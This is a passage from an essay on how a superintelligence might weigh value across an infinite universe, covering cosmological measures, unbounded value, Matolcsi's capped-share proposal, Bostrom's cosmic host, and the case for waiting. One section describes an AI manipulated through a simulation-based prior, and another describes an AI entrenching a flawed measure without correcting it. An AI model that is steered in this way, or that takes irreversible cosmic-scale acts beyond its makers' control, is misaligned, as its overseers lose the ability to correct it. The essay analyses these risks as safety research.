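That is a good reason to keep the discount in physics, but not a reason to apply it in ethics. If Guth and Vanchurin are right, a child born ten billion years from now will live a whole life, and the child's low weight reflects only how we count. If Bousso and colleagues are right, the child is less likely to be born, and the AI should take that into account as it would any other danger. On either view, a child who is born late matters as much as one born earlier.

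Guth and Vanchurin separate probabilities from preferences in the same way. One of their sleepers accepts the cutoff's odds but has to pay rent an hour after the coin toss, so he bets according to how much money he will have when the rent is due. He can do this without disputing any calculation about the multiverse.

An AI with finite influence doesn't need a discount. If its influence might be infinite, it must somehow keep the total finite, but it can choose the discount rate for moral reasons instead of taking it from a cutoff. Matolcsi uses 1% per billion years as an example. In a cooling universe, storing energy is better than using it now if the discount is below about 5.6% per billion years. The AI should therefore save its energy for the far future at Matolcsi's rate, but use it now under the scale-factor cutoff, where the rate is roughly three times that threshold.

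## How to act while the measure is unsettled

A superintelligence would have to act before anyone knew which measure was right, or whether any was. The usual way to handle uncertainty is to give each possibility a credence and choose the act with the best average result. This often fails with measures, because the one with the largest stakes can determine the choice even if it is very unlikely to be right.

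### Why averaging over measures can fail

Suppose an AI can spend a unit of energy today to give someone one good year. It could instead save the energy until space has cooled, when the same unit would pay for up to 10^30 good years. The AI thinks the scale-factor cutoff and the causal patch are equally likely to be right. If it counts a good year *today* as 1, its options are worth:

| | Use now | Save |
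|---|---|---|
| Scale factor | 1 | 10^−60 |
| Causal patch | 1 | 2 × 10^20 |
| Average | 1 | 10^20 |

The AI should save its energy. It would do the same even if it gave the causal patch only a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being correct, because 2 × 10^20 divided by a quadrillion is still 200,000.

Now suppose that the AI counts a good year *after space has cooled* as 1:

| | Use now | Save |
|---|---|---|
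| Scale factor | 10^90 | 10^30 |
| Causal patch | 5 × 10^9 | 10^30 |
| Average | 5 × 10^89 | 10^30 |

Although only the unit has changed, the AI should now use its energy immediately, even if the scale-factor cutoff is very unlikely to be right. Each measure sets the relative value of good years at different dates, but not the value of a good year under one measure relative to a good year under the other.

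The AI could put both measures on one scale by asking what share of the total weight each act affects. This doesn't work for a view that adds up lives without a measure, because the total may not be finite. If the AI gives any credence to that view and to the possibility that its influence is infinite, the infinite stakes outweigh everything else, and the AI acts like a fanatic even though it thinks fanaticism is almost certainly a mistake.

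Uncertainty about how to make decisions can have the same effect. Carlsmith notes that far more lives are at stake if we should treat our choices as evidence about what distant copies of us do. Someone who thinks this decision theory is probably wrong might still have to act on it, depending on how they compare the stakes under it with the stakes under the theory they favor.

### A contradiction in unbounded value

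Christiano proved that, even within a single theory, unbounded value conflicts with very weak principles of choice.

Suppose there is an endless list of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before. For any prize on the list, you would rather have a coin toss between the next prize and nothing than have that prize for certain. Let G be a gamble that gives you prize 1 with a chance of 1/2, prize 2 with a chance of 1/4, prize 3 with a chance of 1/8, and so on.

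1. Replace every prize in G with a coin toss between the next prize and nothing. You prefer each coin toss to the prize it replaces, so the new gamble, H, should be better than G.
2. Work out the chances in H. Half of all the coin tosses give nothing, so the chance of nothing is 1/2. Prize 2 now comes only from the coin toss that replaced prize 1, so its chance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. In the same way, the chance of prize 3 is 1/8.
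3. Compare the two gambles:

| | Nothing | Prize 1 | Prize 2 | Prize 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | … |
| H | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | … |

H is just G with prize 1 taken away, so H is worse than G. But step 1 showed that it is better.

The argument requires only the endless list of prizes and the principle that a gamble gets better if you improve some of its prizes and make none worse. It holds even if you don't maximise expected value or can't compare every pair of gambles.

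An AI could easily face gambles like G, because the number of people in possible universes can grow faster than the universes' probabilities shrink.

One way to keep unbounded value is to use numbers that distinguish between infinite amounts. Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses the hyperreal numbers to compare options with infinite expected value. *PSA* builds on this and suggests that we may not need a measure, because we could add up everything that happens in every possible world. The main difficulty is that the result may depend on the order in which we add. In the example above, H is better than G if we add coin toss by coin toss, but worse if we add prize by prize. *PSA* also says that this approach doesn't explain why we aren't Boltzmann brains.

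### What a limit on value costs

The obvious alternative is to put a limit on how good anything can be. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, shows that this has a drawback too. In their example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for one with a 99.9% chance of giving you ten happy years. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is for 10^50,000 happy years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21, so you will almost certainly die tonight.

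Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory has one of three unwelcome implications. A theory is *reckless* if it implies that we should accept the final ticket, and *timid* if it implies that we should refuse one of the trades along the way, however many years the devil adds. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

A limit on value leads to timidity. Suppose no life can be worth more than 1, and a million happy years are worth 0.9995. Someone who is certain to get those years should refuse any gamble with a 0.1% risk of immediate death, because even if survivors got the best possible life, the gamble would be worth only 0.999 × 1 = 0.999 on average. In *Summary*, Francis gives everyday examples of timidity and recklessness. It would be timid to go without toilet paper because you might be hit by a car on the way to the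 shop, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party you can afford only if you win the lottery.

A limit on the total value of a *world* has another drawback. Each extra good life would add almost nothing in a vast universe but a lot in a small one, so the AI would act mainly on the chance that the universe is small, much like the AI that collected rarities.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) suggests escaping the dilemma by abandoning the theory when it gives absurd results. This is reasonable advice for a person, who can refuse the devil's next offer, but it is harder to apply to a superintelligence because its makers would have to trust its judgement about when to abandon the theory.

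On balance, timidity seems the smaller danger for an AI, because a timid AI may pass up enormous gains but won't risk everyone's future on a one in 10^21 chance.

### Many weightings, each with a capped share

Matolcsi's 2026 proposal in *an attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* puts the limit in a different place. Its name is OSAC, short for Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. Instead of choosing one measure, the agent divides its concern among many weightings of worlds and moments, and none can ever count for more than its share. The agent chooses the act *a* with the highest

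Σ *s*ᵢ *V*ᵢ(*a*),

where *s*ᵢ is the share of concern that goes to weighting *i*, and the shares add up to 1. *V*ᵢ(*a*) is a score, at most 1, for how well things go on average under that weighting if the agent does *a*. It includes the effects of everyone whose decision is logically tied to the agent's, such as its exact copies.

For example, one weighting might cover all of space and time, with a discount of 1% per billion years from the big bang. Suppose it has a 2% share. Filling the whole universe with joy would give it a score of 1 and add 0.02 to the total. If an act raises the joyful fraction of space, counted with this discount, from 0.002 to 0.003, it adds

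0.02 × (0.003 − 0.002) = 0.00002.

If astronomers then find that there are a hundred times as many stars as they thought, the weighting's share stays at 2%. If the agent learns that it can affect only a negligible fraction of space, it loses this 2% and has to pursue what it cares about under the other weightings.

The cap also applies to rival theories. Suppose the agent gives one share to the worlds of theory A, one to the worlds of theory B, and one to both sets of worlds together. It then discovers that theory A implies a trillion times as many people as it had thought. Theory A's people dominate the combined share, but the share that belongs to theory B alone doesn't change. Matolcsi treats religion the same way. He estimates that about one part in 10,000 of his influence comes from acting as if an existing religion were true. The promise of an infinite reward can't increase that fraction,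 so Pascal's wager fails.

### From dramatic worlds back to ordinary ones

Matolcsi doesn't think simplicity deserves special treatment. He finds it about as appealing to weight universes by drama, giving half of one's concern to the most dramatic possible universe, a quarter to the second most dramatic, and so on. He gives weightings based on simplicity only about 0.1% of his concern, and spreads the rest over weightings based on things like drama, beauty and goodness.

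Matolcsi argues that an agent who sees an orderly world should mostly act as if its laws were simple, even if the agent also cares about more dramatic worlds. The most dramatic worlds might contain dragons, and the agent can plan to buy a sword if it sees a dragon. Since we see no dragons, our choices probably have little effect on such worlds.

He puts rough numbers on this. The weightings based on simplicity have 0.1% of his concern, and he can affect them directly. The others have 99.9%, but he gives only a 0.1% weight to the idea that the best way to help their favoured worlds is to act in a world that looks simple. He then divides this by four because such stories are contrived. The influence that comes through the other weightings is therefore

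99.9% × 0.1% × 1/4 ≈ 0.025%,

compared with 0.1% for simplicity, or about a fifth of the total. He lowers this to 10% because it isn't clear that our time is as important in dramatic worlds as it seems to be in simple ones. He finally lowers it to 1% because nobody knows what would help the dramatic worlds. He admits that the numbers are made up.

### Why Boltzmann brains don't take over

Some of the weightings cover such long stretches of time that nearly every observer in them is a Boltzmann brain. Hardly any of those brains see an orderly world, so an agent who does see one can barely change the scores of these weightings. It can change the scores much more for weightings where most observers are ordinary.

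Suppose, with invented numbers, that weightings full of Boltzmann brains have 90% of the agent's concern. The agent and those who decide as it does can affect 10^−30 of the weight there, and a millionth of the weight everywhere else. Its influence is then

- 0.9 × 10^−30, or about 10^−30, through the weightings full of Boltzmann brains;
- 0.1 × 10^−6 = 10^−7 through the others.

The agent should therefore act as if it were an ordinary observer.

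This argument works only because of the cap. If the agent added up moments of experience instead of averaging them, and the weightings full of Boltzmann brains contained 10^60 times as many moments, their contribution would grow from 10^−30 to 10^30 and overwhelm everything else. So someone who cares only about total happiness can't use this argument.

It is also less secure for a superintelligence than for us. An AI that could destroy space could prevent a great many Boltzmann brains, which might be a large effect under the weightings where they are the majority. The cap would limit how much this counted, but in the example the cap is 90%.

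### Betting on a theory that makes life rare

Matolcsi tests OSAC on a puzzle about two theories that seem equally plausible. Both imply there are a million equally real worlds, one for each value of a constant of nature from 1 to 1,000,000. On theory A, all the worlds are habitable. On theory B, only one is, but the theory doesn't specify which. We measure the constant in our world and get 343,551. How confident should we be in theory B?

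Under one popular rule, we should favour theories in proportion to how many observers like us they imply, which gives Theory B a probability of about one in a million. Matolcsi finds this rule too harsh, because it would stop us from accepting that life is rare even given good evidence for it.

Under OSAC, the question becomes how much of the agent's influence comes from worlds where theory B is true. The following table reconstructs the calculation from Matolcsi's figures, with a share of 1 for the broadest weighting:

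| Weighting | Share | Part the agent can affect | Part that depends on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All worlds, on A or B | 1 | 0.5 | almost 0 |
| All worlds, on A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All worlds, on B | 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Worlds with intelligent life, on A or B | 0.5 | 0.5 | almost 0 |
| Worlds with intelligent life, on A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Worlds with intelligent life, on B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
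| Total | | 1.2 | 0.05 |

The agent should bet as if theory B had a probability of 0.05/1.2, or about 4%. If life can never fill more than a negligible part of all worlds, only the three weightings restricted to worlds with life matter, and the agent should bet as if that probability were 0.05/0.6, or about 8%.

Suppose that theory B had predicted that the habitable world would have the value 343,551. People who measure other values don't see a successful prediction, so their decisions are no longer tied to ours. That leaves us with about a millionth of the influence under every weighting except the last, so we should bet on theory B as if it were almost certain. The rule that counts observers like us would leave theory B's probability at 50%, because each theory implies one world with our measurement.

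### Are the shares a matter of taste?

These results are sensible, but they depend on shares that Matolcsi chose. A weighting that assumes one theory gets a tenth of the share of one that covers both. If it got a hundredth, the 4% would fall to about 0.5%. His only firm rule here is that two narrow weightings together should get less than the broad one they divide. That rule would let each narrow weighting get almost half the broad one's share, which would raise the odds to 12.5%. Nothing in the framework makes 4% a better answer than 0.5% or 12.5%.

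Matolcsi accepts this and worries that he could adjust the shares until each puzzle came out as he wanted. He considers the flexibility partly a virtue, because a theory of value should be able to fit our considered judgements. That is fair, but the same flexibility makes agreement with our judgements weak evidence for OSAC. *PSA* objects more generally that weights based on caring seem unmotivated, because our probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on our preferences.

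A further problem is that the cap favours worlds small enough to control. Suppose an AI gives 1% of its concern to worlds no bigger than a solar system, where it could affect half of the total, and 99% to vast worlds, where it could affect a billionth. Perhaps only one in a million of the small worlds has a fake night sky like the one we see. Even so, the AI's influence is

- 0.01 × 0.5 × 10^−6 = 5 × 10^−9 in the small worlds;
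- 0.99 × 10^−9, or about 10^−9, in the vast ones.

The superintelligence would act mainly on the assumption that the stars are fake. Matolcsi could reply that such an odd weighting deserves far less than 1%. That is a natural reply, but the result would again depend entirely on the choice of shares.

OSAC is therefore more useful as a safeguard than as an answer. Whatever the shares, its cap prevents any one measure from dominating the decision merely because more lives are at stake under it. But someone still has to choose the shares, which is a good reason not to rush that choice.

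### How much does waiting cost?

Matolcsi plans to leave most big decisions to a "Long Reflection", a period when people think through their values, perhaps with trusted AI advisers, before they commit resources irreversibly. Until then, he mainly tries to keep options open. A superintelligence could treat the choice of measure the same way, if it wouldn't lose too much by waiting.

The main loss is that galaxies keep passing out of reach. We can reach things up to about 16 billion light-years away, and on a grid that stretches with space, each year of delay shortens this distance by one light-year. Volume is the cube of distance, so the reachable volume shrinks each year by a fraction of

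3 / (16 billion) ≈ 1 / (5 billion).

That is roughly as much matter as our group of galaxies contains. The fraction is the same for probes that travel at half the speed of light, because their range and yearly loss are both halved.

| Delay | Reachable matter lost |
|---|---|
| One year | 1 part in 5 billion |
| A century | 1 part in 50 million |
| A million years | 0.02% |

A century of reflection would be worthwhile if it made the AI even slightly more likely to use the other galaxies well. Stars also waste fuel meanwhile, but more slowly. The Sun turns only about one part in 15 trillion of its mass into light each year.

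The AI can avoid even these losses by settling galaxies before it decides what to do with them. Probes could secure the matter and wait for instructions. Instructions sent by radio would travel twice as fast as a probe moving at half the speed of light, so they would catch up even if the AI sent them a billion years later. This plan is good under the scale-factor cutoff, and also if the AI uses no measure and its influence is finite. Under the causal patch, the plan gains little, but it uses only a tiny part of the energy that the AI could save. A century of thought would be a disaster only under the proper-time cutoff, which physicists have other reasons to reject.

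People alive now can't wait for the measure to be settled, since around 60 million die each year. Helping them would take a negligible share of even one galaxy's resources, so the AI could do it under almost any compromise between measures.

Irreversible acts need more caution. If the AI starts a new universe, triggers the decay of the vacuum or sends out probes that will never accept new instructions, it can't correct a mistake later. The value of these acts also depends most on the choice of measure, so an AI that is unsure about the measure should leave them until last.

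### Leaving room for others

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) gives a different reason to keep options open. The "cosmic host" is whoever has the most influence over the universe at the largest scale, which might be advanced civilisations, other superintelligences, the operators of a simulation or a god. Bostrom thinks one probably exists, partly because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations. Its members might share norms even if they never meet, because each could work out what the others would do and take it into account.

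We may have moral and practical reasons to respect such norms, much as a guest has reason to follow house rules. Bostrom therefore suggests building a superintelligence that would be a good cosmic citizen. We could also save our resources until we hear from the host or know about as much as it does.

Bostrom lists several ways to divide influence over the norms, such as one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of energy, and argues that we shouldn't simply pick the one we find fairest and insist on it. An AI with a built-in measure would do something similar, because it would have decided on its own how much weight everyone else gets.

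However, the host can't settle the measure problem for us. If it has infinitely many members with different values, it is unclear what "most of them" want until someone chooses a way to weigh them. Bostrom's advice is more useful as a reason for modesty. He notes that humans would much prefer a guaranteed galaxy to a 1% chance of a hundred galaxies, and suggests that the host may welcome newcomers whose desires are this easy to satisfy. This is an argument for capped values whichever measure is right.

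### Should the makers fix a measure at the start?

One argument for building a fixed measure into an AI is that the AI would be more predictable, and nobody could talk it into adopting a different measure. An AI that is free to reflect might reach a conclusion its makers would find monstrous, and they might not be able to tell whether it had understood something they had missed or had made a mistake.

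Every candidate measure has known faults. Under simplicity weighting, an AI would have reason to build landmarks, and under the proper-time cutoff it would neglect anything that took more than an instant. An AI that adopted either measure would also have no reason to correct the fault, because by that measure there would be no fault.

A measure in the AI's *prior* can do as much harm as one in its values. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi describes what might happen to an AI that predicts its future by weighting programs by their length. We seem to live in the short period when a species either spreads through space or dies out. A later civilisation that controlled whole galaxies could run vast numbers of simulations of this period. Matolcsi estimates that even with a one-in-a-billion chance of such a civilisation spending a billionth of its resources on them, the simulated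 versions would far outnumber the real ones. The AI would then conclude that it was probably in a simulation, and whoever ran the simulations could steer its real-world copies by choosing what the simulated ones see next.

The alternative is to rely on reflection, which requires an AI that is good at philosophy. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai lists problems that people who make decisions about AI mostly don't know about or don't understand, including the foundations of probability and decision theory, and the possibility of influencing universes much larger than ours. Dai hopes that AI advisers could explain such problems, but worries that it may be much easier to make an AI look good at philosophy than to make it good. Dai's first choice is therefore to pause AI development, and the second is to improve AI's philosophical ability.

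Bostrom thinks a short, voluntary pause by a leading developer carries little risk, but that a global ban could become permanent and leave the world without superintelligence. The measure problem alone doesn't justify a pause, since people can build an AI without deciding how it should weigh the parts of an infinite universe. They could instead forbid it to take irreversible steps on a cosmic scale until people have had time to think, and limit how much any one theory can influence its decisions. These rules are much easier to state than a measure, and a mistake in them would probably do less damage.

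### The case for ignoring the question today

Many people will think that none of this should affect what anyone does now. One commenter on Dai's list argued that problems about larger universes don't need to be solved before we have an aligned AI. The commenter added that if people have discussed a problem for years and nobody can explain how it would lead to a catastrophe, it probably won't lead to one.

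The ordinary priorities also look much the same with or without a measure. Carlsmith concludes that infinite stakes give us a reason to aim for a wiser and more capable future, which already seemed a good idea on finite grounds. He calls this "wisdom longtermism" because on this view the future matters for what people will understand, not only for how many there will be. It differs from the usual view mainly in putting less weight on making the future as large as possible. Someone who wants a wise civilisation to exist at all may refuse to trade one certain galaxy for a 0.00001% chance of a billion, even though the gamble is worth a hundred galaxies on average.

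Carlsmith acknowledges a gap in this argument. To prove that we should aim for a wiser future, we would need a way to compare gambles with infinite stakes, which we hope that future will provide. Without such a method, nobody can rigorously show that the plan is better than converting as many people as possible to whichever religion promises the largest heaven. He also warns that waiting is risky, because there may be no wiser descendants to take over the problem if we live in a simulation or if nearly all civilisations at our stage die out.

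The case for ignoring the question is still convincing for most people and most decisions about AI, but not for those who design an AI's values or the way it forms beliefs. They can explain how a catastrophe would happen. An AI that consistently applied the wrong measure could waste most of what it controls, or let nearly everyone who depends on it suffer, without ever concluding that it had made a mistake.
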